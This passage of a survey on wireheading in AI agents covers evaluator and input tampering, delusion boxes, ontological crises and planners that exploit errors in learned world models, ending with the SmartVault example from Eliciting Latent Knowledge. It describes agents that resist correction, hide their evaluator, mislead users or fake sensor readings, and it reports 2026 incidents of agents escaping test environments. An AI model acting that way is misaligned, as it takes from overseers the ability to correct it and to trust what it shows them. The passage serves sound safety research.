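However, an agent that ignores future changes may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, several more removing them to make room for diamonds. An agent that planned for the correction could avoid this waste, but would also have a reason to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing between the two designs based on whether it matters more to protect the evaluator from accidents or to let the user change it.

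Some common learning algorithms may already resemble one or the other. SARSA learns the value of an action partly from the action it actually takes next, so its estimates can reflect later changes in its behaviour. Q-learning instead assumes it will take whichever next action it currently estimates to be best. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA naturally plan around changes, and that Q-learning naturally ignores them.

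### Three assumptions

These conclusions depend on assumptions about the evaluator, which Everitt and colleagues describe as arrows missing from their causal diagrams.

**The evaluator is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fails if others can read the evaluator. An agent might then change its evaluator to convince a trading partner that it will cooperate, even though its present evaluator assigns no value to cooperation for its own sake.

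**The evaluator is uninformative.** The agent learns nothing from it about how the world will develop. This assumption fails if, for example, the user's reaction to a changed evaluator would reveal something useful. An agent that plans around changes might then alter its evaluator as an experiment. The agent that ignores changes doesn't need this assumption, as long as it supposes that its future self won't look at the evaluator.

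**The evaluator is state-based.** It scores what happens in the world, regardless of which evaluator is installed. Suppose instead that the present evaluator gives a point for every step at which the installed evaluator prints more than 50. It would then award a point at every step of a future in which the installed program always prints 100, so current-evaluator planning favors replacing the evaluator with that program. A designer could make this mistake by telling a planner to keep its performance score high. Heinisch similarly remarked that an agent's choice may depend on whether its utility function includes preferences about its own future contents.

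The state-based assumption also rules out a penalty for changing the evaluator. Such a penalty would discourage the agent from overwriting its evaluator but could also give the agent a reason to resist corrections to it.

### Six things an agent could corrupt

An evaluator is only one of the parts that an agent might reach. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, start with AIXI, which can affect only the outside world, and gradually place more of its parts within its reach. They call the resulting agents partially embedded. Their diagrams contain six targets:

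| Target | How the agent corrupts it | When it has a possible incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrites the number | Whenever it maximises the signal |
| Reward function | Replaces the program with one that gives every state the maximum | Whenever it maximises that program's future output |
| Observation | Replaces the incoming data | When reward depends on observations |
| Observation function | Changes how the world produces data | When reward depends on observations |
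| Belief | Edits the stored belief | When reward depends on beliefs |
| Belief-updating program | Makes it treat all data as evidence for the most rewarding belief | When reward depends on beliefs |

Computing the score from an agent's beliefs instead of its observations could therefore create new targets for tampering. Majha and colleagues are unsure whether an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability could corrupt them. But they point out that even a perfect updating rule would be stored in memory that the agent might edit.

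They tested the first four kinds of corruption in AIXIjs, using approximations of AIXI in square grids between 7 and 20 tiles wide. The agent knew the layout but had to find a dispenser that sometimes gave a high reward. It lost a little reward for moving and more for hitting a wall. In each version, one blue tile let the agent corrupt a single target. In the version that replaced the reward signal, the tile gave a reward of about 10¹⁶ at every later step. In another, it made every state yield the maximum reward. In the other two, it made every later observation show a reward dispenser, either by replacing the observation data or by changing the program that produced it.

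In all four versions, agents that looked far enough ahead consistently used the blue tile, as the diagrams predicted. Some agents didn't discover the opportunity because their planning was too limited. Majha and colleagues illustrate this with individual runs and don't report success rates. More importantly, every agent was a reinforcement learner maximising future reward. The version with a replaceable reward function shows what a hedonistic agent does, but the experiments don't test current-evaluator planning because no agent scored the future with its original function.

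Majha and colleagues also offer a formal definition. Roughly, an agent is wirehead-vulnerable if access to its internal parts leads it to follow different policies from those it would follow if it could affect only the outside world. It is strongly vulnerable if the two sets of policies have nothing in common. The definition applies only to environments in which neither set contains every possible policy. They don't yet know how to tell the two kinds of vulnerability apart reliably, and concede that the definition may count desirable repairs as wireheading.

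It may also count an agent as wireheading when the agent is only protecting itself. The agent that avoids the user in the grid world would have no reason to do so if its weights could never change. Its behaviour therefore depends on access to its evaluator, though it never gives itself an easier goal. Avoiding correction is a real failure, but calling it wireheading obscures the difference between an agent that changes its goal and one that keeps others from changing it.

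### Corruption from outside

A planner that scores plans with its current evaluator has one less reason to corrupt that evaluator, but faults and attackers can still corrupt it. The theorem about realistic agents covers only changes that the agent makes itself. In Ring and Orseau's second set of thought experiments, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code.

Suppose a memory fault turns a planner's preference for diamonds into a preference for rocks. The planner then uses the preference for rocks as its current evaluator to score every future, including one in which an engineer repairs the fault. An agent that takes changes to its evaluator into account when planning would try to prevent such a fault beforehand but resist the repair afterwards, while an agent that ignores those changes would do neither.

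Ordinary security measures therefore still matter. Yampolskiy thinks that hiding, encrypting or hardwiring a reward function would probably work for early systems, but that a superintelligent system might break the protection or get around it through other people. A current-evaluator planner is easier to protect against tampering because it has no incentive to break the protection for a higher score. The protection mainly has to guard against accidents and other agents.

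### The incentive to guard the evaluator

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems have a basic drive to preserve their goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future self still pursues it. One of his examples, which Yampolskiy quotes, is a machine whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible and which counts its wins in memory. The machine could increase the counter without winning. But if its world model correctly represents chess and winning, it will predict that a version of itself that spends its time doing this wins fewer games, so it will try to avoid becoming that version.

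An agent that scores plans with its current evaluator doesn't overwrite that evaluator, which is reassuring if the agent's goal is right. If the goal is wrong, the same way of planning gives the agent an incentive to stop its designers from changing it. The agent may hide the evaluator, mislead the user or disable the update mechanism. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows or helps people to correct it, and a realistic agent is not corrigible by default.

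Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe two related problems. A realistic agent that is supposed to learn its goal by gradually revising its utility function has an incentive to stop the learning and keep the function it started with. Designers may also make an agent try unfamiliar actions to learn more about the world, but those actions usually lower its expected utility in the short term, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. In both cases the agent is protecting its present utility function from a process its designers deliberately built in.

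Ignoring changes to the evaluator removes the agent's incentive to resist them, but also its incentive to prevent accidental ones. Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about its goal and have it learn from people's behaviour, so that it can accept a correction as evidence about the goal.

### When the planner makes mistakes

Yampolskiy doubts that rational agents will reliably refuse to wirehead. He discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die. But this assumes he knows what the pill does. An agent that finds an unlabelled pill has to predict its effect, and no agent can do that perfectly in a complex world.

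Yampolskiy supposes that an agent correctly analyses a change to its reward function 99% of the time. He concludes that a superintelligent machine making trillions of decisions per second would go astray as soon as someone turned it on.

The calculation assumes that every ordinary decision is an opportunity for self-modification and that every wrong analysis leads to a harmful change. A cautious planner could reject every change it wasn't sure about, so most of its mistakes would be missed improvements. The Gödel machine, which demands a proof before each change, is an extreme case. But caution only helps when the planner recognises that an action will modify it, and the rover that drives into a rock may not recognise this.

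Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might conclude that its real purpose was to achieve goals in general, and so switch to easier ones. But the current-evaluator planner's selection rule doesn't include that purpose. The planner would score the switch highly only if its present evaluator valued achieving goals as such, which would violate the state-based assumption.

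Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, give a more precise account of how errors matter. They extend the 2016 model of realistic agents to agents that are almost, but not perfectly, rational. In one case, an agent knows its goal and its environment but may choose actions that fall short of the best available value by a small amount, ε. Let γ be the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the chess example. In the worst case, the value that the agent loses from step *t* onwards is

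loss = the smaller of ε/γ^(*t* − 1) and 1/(1 − γ).

Discounting can make the loss grow exponentially. Harm that begins *t* − 1 steps from now counts today for only γ^(*t* − 1) of its eventual size. An agent that tolerates an error of ε today can therefore accept a change that will cause a loss of ε/γ^(*t* − 1) then.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss starts at 0.01 and reaches its maximum of 10 by step 67. With γ = 0.99, it doesn't reach its maximum of 100 until step 918, so agents that care less about the future can deteriorate faster.

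Errors of knowledge are less dangerous in this model. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function, world model or discount factor may still choose perfectly according to what it believes. It has no reason to change its knowledge in ways it considers worse, so its loss doesn't grow over time. For example, with γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01 in the utility function, the worst-case loss remains 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2.

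This partly supports Yampolskiy, because small errors can accumulate into a complete loss of the original goal even if each one stays within a fixed bound. But Tětek and colleagues calculate what could happen in the worst case and don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this badly. Their model also lets an agent make any change to itself at any time, with no human able to correct it. It assumes the agent knows how each modification would change it, so it doesn't directly cover Gandhi's unlabelled pill.

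### When there is no finished evaluator to use

Current-evaluator planning needs a program that can be run on an imagined future, and for many goals nobody knows how to write one. Demski's hard problem of wireheading is how to keep an agent directed at what people value when its designers can't put those values into an evaluator. If the agent's goal is to satisfy a person, it might change the person to make them easier to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking more of it. An agent that gives people this drug leaves its own program intact but tampers with the people its goal refers to.

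Demski also describes a case in which the easy problem becomes the hard one even though the agent's utility function is fixed. The agent might know the definition of its utility function but be unable to work out the function's values, just as a person can know what "the millionth digit of pi" means without knowing the digit. The agent then has to estimate its utility function by reasoning about it, and its actions may be connected to the answer.

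His example is an AI that tries to do what an idealised human society would decide after careful deliberation. The AI can't simulate the whole society, so it reasons about what the society would conclude. Suppose it works out that the society would simulate the real world, including an exact copy of the AI. Suppose also that this copy could escape and take control of the society's deliberations. The copy will decide whatever the AI decides, so the AI could decide to take control and make the society choose values that are easy to satisfy. The AI would then have influenced the evaluator's output without anyone altering its code.

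Demski tentatively proposes that the AI ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of its utility function, and choose as if those actions affected only the real world. The grid-world agent that ignores changes to its weights does something similar, but its weights are stored on particular tiles, so a designer can specify exactly which effects it should ignore. For an agent that reasons about an imaginary society, the designer would first have to separate the agent's influence on the answer from its evidence about the answer.

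## An agent that scores its beliefs about the world instead of its observations

Current-evaluator planning removes an agent's incentive to change the evaluator, the program that scores its plans. Input tampering is still possible because the evaluator can only score the information it receives. In the example of the self-driving car with the GPS bug, the evaluator still counts arrival as success, but the GPS receiver incorrectly shows that the car has arrived.

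### Pictures on the lens

Everitt and colleagues built this problem into a second version of their grid world. The agent sees only four tiles to its upper right, and the evaluator counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Each visit to a certain tile adds a fake diamond to one part of the agent's view, where it stays when the agent moves. The highest-scoring plan is to fill the view with fake diamonds and then go to the goal area. The grid has only one real diamond, so the agent can't score as high without the fakes.

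Scoring imagined futures with the present evaluator doesn't help, because that evaluator counts the diamonds in the agent's view, and in the imagined future the view is full of them.

When an agent puts a picture in front of its camera, it is hard to say what the agent has changed, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering by the relationship between the evaluator's input and the features of the world that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are. This relationship normally varies a little, for example when the agent turns its head. The agent tampers when it changes the relationship beyond the range the designers intended.

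The agent has less incentive to cover the evaluator's camera if it also steers by that camera, because it would blind itself. If the evaluator has a separate camera, the agent can cover it without affecting its own view.

An evaluator could also look at the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In the grid world, it could give credit only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops, which is the best way to gather the real diamond. Everitt and colleagues show that such an evaluator exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But a designer who could write it would already know what the agent should do, and could program those steps directly.

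Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, describes the general difficulty. Suppose people want an agent to put an apricot on a plate, so they give it the goal of getting a button pressed, and an observer presses the button whenever she sees an apricot there. This works as long as only real apricots lead to button presses. A more capable agent could get the same signal with an easily made fake apricot or by taking control of the button.

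### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, and then compute utility from the states of that model. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see as he writes. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he can't hear them, so he believes they are resting and judges them to be reasonably happy. He makes this judgment from his model of the world, because his current observations don't include the dogs. When he watches a film, his observations change a great deal, but he uses them to update his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the real one.

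In the formal version, the agent looks for the program *q* that best explains its history *h*, giving shorter programs more weight to begin with. The program has internal states that the agent may never observe directly. The utility of the history is then

utility of *h* = sum over possible sequences of internal states of (probability of the sequence, given *h* and *q*) × (utility of the sequence).

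The designer has to specify the goal before the agent has learned its model, so the goal can't refer to the model's variables. Hibbard instead has the designer write a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent look for the part of its model that fits. He accepts that this can't work if the designer knows nothing about the environment.

### Why the agent leaves the box off

The main variable in one of Hibbard's two examples is either true or false, which we can picture as a lamp that is on or off. The lamp stays the same for four steps, and then a coin toss decides its next state. At each step the agent guesses whether the lamp will be on at the next step, and it scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The agent also has a delusion box, which it can use to make itself see the lamp as on or off, whatever the lamp's actual state.

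The agent first has to learn that the lamp is different from its own view of the lamp. If it uses the box for a step or two and then stops, its view returns to what it was before. Something other than the view must have stored the earlier value, so the learned model includes a separate variable for the lamp. The goal refers to "the environment variable that is observed", which is the lamp in this model.

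With the box off, the agent guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average score of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box always on, it can't find out how the coin landed, and its average falls to 0.5. The result would be different if its goal were to match its own view, since it could set the view to agree with each guess:

| What the guess has to match | Box off | Box on |
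|---|---|---|
| The agent's view of the lamp | 0.875 | 1 |
| The lamp in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard's general explanation is that such an agent scores best when it is nearly certain about the states that matter, and that it needs observations to become certain. It also needs a record of its own actions to work out that an observation came from the delusion box.

The agent has an incentive to know the lamp's state, and it looks at the lamp only for that reason. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world would have no further reason to observe it. Even in the lamp example, the agent only has to look once per cycle, right after the coin toss. It could leave the box on for the other three steps without losing anything, though this would do no harm.

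A more serious limitation is that the agent's actions don't affect the lamp. It can only guess, so its goal rewards accurate beliefs directly. If it could jam the lamp in one position, it would do so and guess correctly every time. A planner that delivers diamonds has a different reason to keep its camera clear, since a clear view may help it choose better actions. Hibbard acknowledges that he has shown only by example that this approach prevents self-delusion, and has not proved it for any broad class of agents.

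### Has the risk moved into the model?

Everitt and colleagues analyse Hibbard's proposal with their causal diagrams. They give the evaluator the agent's belief state, which summarises what the agent has inferred from its history. The belief state might be a list of probabilities or the internal numbers of a neural network. Observations still keep the agent's beliefs tied to reality, but a picture on the lens no longer counts as a diamond if those beliefs reflect that the agent put the picture there.

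The score now depends on how the model encodes a belief. Suppose that in state 1 the robot has delivered the diamond and in state 2 it hasn't, and that the evaluator returns the first number in the belief state. One model encodes 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), which scores 0.9. Its successor lists the states in the opposite order and encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), which scores 0.1. The world and the agent's beliefs about it haven't changed, but the agent now scores higher if it leaves the diamond undelivered. The agent could cause such a change by tampering, and engineers could cause it just by training the model further.

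An agent that takes future changes to its model into account may have an incentive to preserve its current model, as it may with its evaluator. It could then resist training that would make the model more accurate, or allow the training but make sure that the evaluator changes to match.

An agent that plans as if it will always use its present model has no incentive to influence later models. Everitt and colleagues derive this for a fixed evaluator and a model that affects the world only through the agent's actions. The result also requires the agent to assume that its future selves won't treat a new model as information about the world. Because it plans as if its model will never change, such an agent also has no incentive to protect the model from accidental damage.

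This deals with tampering, but Everitt and colleagues add that the evaluator must be able to tell from the agent's beliefs whether it has done the task. An agent whose model has not been tampered with can still fail this requirement in two ways.

The evaluator may misinterpret an accurate model. For example, the belief state might correctly record a picture of a diamond on the lens, and the evaluator might treat the picture as a diamond. The planner then only has to find beliefs that the evaluator scores too highly, which is evaluator error exploitation. One advantage of an agent that doesn't tamper with its model is that its beliefs keep a stable relationship to the world, so designers can, at least in principle, learn to interpret them.

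The model may also never represent the difference between a real outcome and a fake one. If engineers train a model to predict observations, representing a fact improves its predictions only if that fact could affect some future observation. In the grid world, the real positions of the diamonds can affect future observations, because trying to add a fifth picture removes all the pictures and clears the view. If the pictures covered the view permanently, keeping track of the diamonds behind them wouldn't improve the model's predictions. Improving the evaluator can't recover information that the beliefs don't contain. But designers can choose to give credit only when the history makes it clear that the agent has done the task. The agent then has an incentive to seek observations that would show this, if any are available.

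A toy problem from Arbital shows how hard it can be to teach the distinction. The designers first restrict the agent's actions so that it can get the signal only by producing apricots. They then allow more actions, including easier ways to get the signal. The data from the first phase fit the goals "produce apricots" and "produce the signal" equally well.

One approach is to train the agent not to interfere with the signal. A second signal would at first indicate when the agent had cheated, and the designers would later switch it off to see whether the agent still avoided cheating. Another approach is to identify the apricot as a hidden cause of the agent's observations and define the goal in terms of that cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky comments on the page that training against tampering is closer to something people could try, but that he has more hope for the second approach if somebody else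 interferes with the button. An agent that wants apricots should go on producing them in that case, whereas one that has only learned not to cheat might be fooled by the other person's cheating. When the page was written, nobody had tested the toy problem.

### When the model's categories change

A goal defined on a model can also fail because the model improves. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may not refer to atoms, and it can no longer score states of the world, even though nobody has tampered with anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things and states that a model contains.

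A goal defined on observations doesn't need translating when the agent changes its model, because the set of possible observations stays the same. De Blanc considers such a goal unsatisfactory because a signal is only a proxy for changes in the world and the agent may manipulate it. A designer therefore has to choose between a goal that the agent can satisfy with a delusion box and one that needs translating whenever the model's categories change.

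His proposed translation assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. To find the best translation, a program searches for a pair of maps between the models, one in each direction. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should match the first model's prediction as closely as possible. The two models should also predict similar observations.

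De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
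| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent's goal is still the right-hand end, as it should be. But this case is easy because the agent can observe when it has reached that end. If its goal had been the third square from the left, the same table would give full utility to the fourth square and only about half to the third. The translation preserves the square's position next to the right-hand end, but the designer may have meant something else by "third".

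The method doesn't depend on the order in which a model lists its states, so it could correct the switch from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), as long as the two states behave differently or look different. It couldn't help if a real diamond and a fake one produce the same observations and respond identically to every action, because a translation that swaps them would fit as well as one that doesn't.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only if the models have a finite number of states and the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models. An agent could instead use Hibbard's descriptions to look for John Smith again in each new model, but the description might fit nothing in the model, or several things.

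### Delusion boxes that the model doesn't recognise

Hibbard's reply that a bad model causes simpler problems than wireheading is good when the model's errors show up in what the agent observes. A model that confuses pistols with hair dryers makes wrong predictions, and more data can correct it. But a model can predict all of the agent's observations correctly and still be wrong about the world that produces them. More data would not correct such a model, and the agent could seem competent while failing at its goal.

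Demski divides the delusion box problem, like wireheading, into an easy part and a hard part. The easy part is a box the agent knows about. An agent whose goal is defined on its world model knows that the images in the box aren't real, so it gives a low score to any plan to enter it. Even if it entered by accident, it would get no credit as long as it knew what had happened. The hard part is that nobody can build a perfect model of the real world, so some situations may count as success in the model but not in reality. Demski asks how anyone could guarantee that an agent will avoid these "generalized delusion boxes".

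Suppose a planner has to keep a river clean, and its model includes only the pollutants that its sensors can detect. It might persuade a factory to switch to a chemical that the sensors miss. The planner would then believe the river is clean, even though its sensors work properly and it hasn't touched its evaluator or its model. Unlike an agent that tapes pictures to its lens, this planner doesn't know that the river is still polluted.

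Hibbard's design removes the incentive to use a delusion box if the agent's model represents it as a delusion box, but not if the model represents it as part of the real world. Designers therefore have to make the model accurate in the respects that matter to the goal, and accurate predictions alone don't guarantee this.

### Later work on utility functions for AIXI

Hibbard's examples used small worlds. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) returned to AIXI and showed how to give it a wide range of goals without any reward. Their version can use any continuous utility function on histories. Continuity roughly means that events in the distant future make less and less difference to the total utility. They prove that an optimal policy exists for any such function, but one may not exist if the function isn't continuous. For example, suppose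 an agent can collect a single payment at any step *t*, worth 1 − 1/*t*. It always does better by waiting one more step, so no policy is best.

Wyeth and Hutter also consider what the agent should assume when its models stop making predictions, as some of the programs in AIXI's prior do. Researchers have often interpreted this as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest interpreting it as ignorance about what happens next, and they study an agent that assumes the worst when this happens.

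The interpretation can change what the agent does. In one example, a safe action earns 1 point and a risky action earns 2, but each risky action has a 50% chance of ending the predictions before the points arrive. Points from the first step are weighted by 1/2, those from the second by 1/4, and so on. If the end of the predictions means death, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, and the worst that can happen is 1 point at every step from then on, always choosing the risky action is worth 4/3, so it is the better choice.

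This sort of pessimism might make an agent wary of situations about which its models predict nothing. It offers less protection against a generalised delusion box, where the models still predict observations successfully. The framework also allows goals defined purely on observations, including that of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, which uses the delusion box. In his post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the paper as seemingly the first general and rigorous treatment of its subject. He doesn't expect it to be easy to write a utility function that is both safe and useful, and he says the paper doesn't directly address that problem.

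## Planners with a learned world model and a learned or hard-wired cost

Engineers can build planners, unlike AIXI, which nobody can build. In a typical design, the world model is a neural network trained on recorded data, and a search program looks for the sequence of actions with the best score. The search relies only on predictions and scores, so it may choose a plan because a prediction or score is wrong.

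### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a design of this kind. Its cost module assigns a single number to each state that the world model predicts. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes this number as the agent's level of discomfort.

The cost module has two parts, a hard-wired intrinsic cost and a trainable critic. Training can't change the intrinsic cost, which covers immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a hard-coded rule. The critic is a network that predicts future intrinsic cost. According to slides from a lecture that LeCun (2022) gave that April, the agent keeps a short-term memory of past states and their intrinsic costs, and the critic learns to predict later costs from earlier states. A robot with a nearly flat battery may have a low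 intrinsic cost now, but a trained critic would predict a high cost if such states had usually led to high intrinsic costs.

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a more recent set of slides, shows how the planner uses costs. A task cost applies to the final state of the plan, and guardrail costs, which represent safety constraints, apply to the states along the way. In the simplest version, the planner adds them up:

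cost of a plan = task cost of the final predicted state + sum over steps of (guardrail cost of the predicted state at that step)

A robot fetching coffee might have a task cost equal to the distance between the cup and the table, and a guardrail cost that rises steeply when its arm gets close to a person. The search would reject any plan in which the model predicts that the arm hits someone.

The slides advise researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of this kind of planning, except to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome.

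This exception affects whether the design has a reward channel. The 2022 slides call the critic "equivalent to a critic in RL", and the intrinsic cost trains it much as a reward would, with the sign reversed. A version with a critic therefore partly keeps the reward channel under another name, while one that only compares predicted states with a fixed goal has no such channel.

### The claim that the design is safe

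In a talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, LeCun calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", and says that language models depend on fine-tuning instead. Fine-tuning makes bad outputs less likely but can't rule them out. A guardrail cost has the advantage of applying to every plan the search considers, including plans for situations that never came up in training. Engineers could also add a guardrail without retraining the world model.

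LeCun thinks the remaining work is ordinary engineering. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. He still held this view in October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) quotes him calling such incidents "totally preventable" and blaming badly designed test environments. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, reports that he told a meeting in Seoul on 12 October that better system architecture and safety engineering could control these risks.

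LeCun's paper and public statements suggest that the architecture could lead to AI that is controllable, kind and empathetic. The most direct criticism comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he accepts that the architecture could do this, but only if someone solves the hard technical problem of writing a suitable intrinsic cost, which plays roughly the role of innate human drives such as pain. Simple attempts go badly wrong. If the cost is the amount of human pain, for example, the best plan might be to keep everyone under anaesthetic.

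Making the intrinsic cost immutable doesn't fix a bad cost. "Immutable" means only that training leaves the module alone, so the agent may still be able to reach the hardware. If the agent could physically alter the module, a critic that predicts the module's future output might favour doing so, like the planner that predicts its own printout.

The comparison with aircraft also has a weakness. Turbulence hits a wing more or less at random, so a small flaw may never matter. A planner searches through thousands of plans and keeps the one with the lowest cost, so it is good at finding flaws in the cost and the world model.

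### How search selects for errors

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all equally good, with a true value of 10. Its evaluator makes a random error on each one. The errors average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the scores fall between 9 and 11. The evaluator has no bias, and most of its scores are nearly right. But the planner picks the plan with the highest score, which here is simply the plan with the largest error in its favour:

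| Plans compared | Average score of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 13.2 | 10 |

The more plans the planner compares, the more it overestimates the value of the plan it picks. This does no harm here, because every plan is equally good. If the true values also varied with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans would score about 4.6 above average, and its true value would be about 2.3 above average. The planner would get only half the gain it predicted, but the search would still be worthwhile.

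The outcome is worse when errors are rare and large. Suppose that true values average 0, again with a standard deviation of 1, and that the evaluator is exactly right about most plans. For one plan in 500, a fault adds 10 to the score. Any faulty plan then beats every sound one:

| Plans compared | Chance of including a faulty plan | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1.5 |
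| 100 | 18% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 0.9 |

The result improves when the planner searches 100 plans instead of 10, but gets worse when it searches 1,000, even though the chosen plan's score keeps rising. An engineer who tested this planner with a small search would probably conclude that the evaluator worked.

### Fireballs that went out

In an early example, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. They then trained a controller entirely inside the imitation and moved it to the real game. They scored the controller during training by the number of time steps it survived, so the example does involve reward, but the failure came from the learned model.

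In the model's imitation of the game, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting, and it could make a fireball disappear as it started to form, but neither trick worked in the real game. When the model's predictions were set to be nearly deterministic, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model and 193 in the game, slightly fewer than the 210 that random play achieved.

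Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the model's predictions more random, which made its mistakes harder for the controller to rely on. At the best setting, the controller survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. With still more randomness, it did worse in both.

### When a longer search finds a worse plan

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the same problem in planners that use no reward. They tested several published world models, including DINO-WM and LeWM, which both appear in LeCun's 2026 slides. The planner gets a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final state is as close to that picture as possible.

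One of the search programs Tian and colleagues tested, the cross-entropy method, works in rounds. It samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and uses those to decide where to sample next. The planner normally runs 30 rounds and carries out its final plan. The researchers also ran the plan from every earlier round in a simulator, to see whether the search had found a working plan and then discarded it.

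In the Wall task, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. After 11 rounds of search, the planner's current plan solved 56% of the 148 problems. After 30 rounds, it solved only 39%, even though the predicted cost had kept falling. When Tian and colleagues extended the search to 60 rounds, success fell to 28%. In one failure, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. None of these planners had guardrails, but a guardrail that relied on the same predictions would have missed the same errors.

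Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the search chose actions that were too large. The model's prediction error on held-out data looked normal, so the usual check did not reveal the mistake.

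The final plan failed on 52% of the Wall problems that some round had solved. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, it failed on 5%. They ran the same test on 13 combinations of world model, task and search program. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so a learned model doesn't always lead to this kind of failure.

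### Trying to catch the bad plans

In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun thinks that future systems should predict how reliable their own predictions are. He has curiosity in mind, since an agent could learn by trying actions whose results it can't predict. A cautious planner could use the same ability as a safeguard, by avoiding those actions.

Bad plans are hard to detect because the search has already selected plans whose predicted futures look good. Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores could separate plans that still worked from plans that had stopped working. On their scale, 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall. The best score based on the model's predictions got 0.56 there and 0.63 on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The predicted states for bad plans usually closely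 resembled real states from the training data, so they didn't look unusual.

Penalising uncertainty during the search worked better than trying to spot bad plans afterwards. When Tian and colleagues penalised plans on which five versions of the model disagreed, success on Wall rose from 39% to 61%. Their own method raised it to 76%. It uses a small network to estimate the action needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions differ from that estimate. On Wall, this would penalise plans with actions that were too large.

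Even with this method, the final plan still failed on 10% of the Wall problems that an earlier plan had solved. The method brought no significant gain in the six combinations that had worked well without it, and in one of them success dropped from 67% to 52%. The penalty is also part of the score, so a stronger search could in principle find plans that exploit the penalty's errors too.

A simpler safeguard is to let the agent see what happened and plan again. On Wall, the standard planner solved 88% of the problems by its second plan, although this test also stopped each search after 10 rounds, before the plans got worse. Replanning helps because the agent can see that a failed plan fell short of the goal, so it would not help if the failure looked like success.

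### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI that receives no reward and guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the current camera images and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the cameras will show. A search program then looks for the actions whose predicted images look best to a person.

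Suppose a thief breaks in and the search compares two plans. The first is to try to trap the thief, and the predictor gives a 90% chance that the cameras will still show the diamond afterwards. The second is to have a robot arm put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, and the search picks this plan because the predicted chance rises to 99%.

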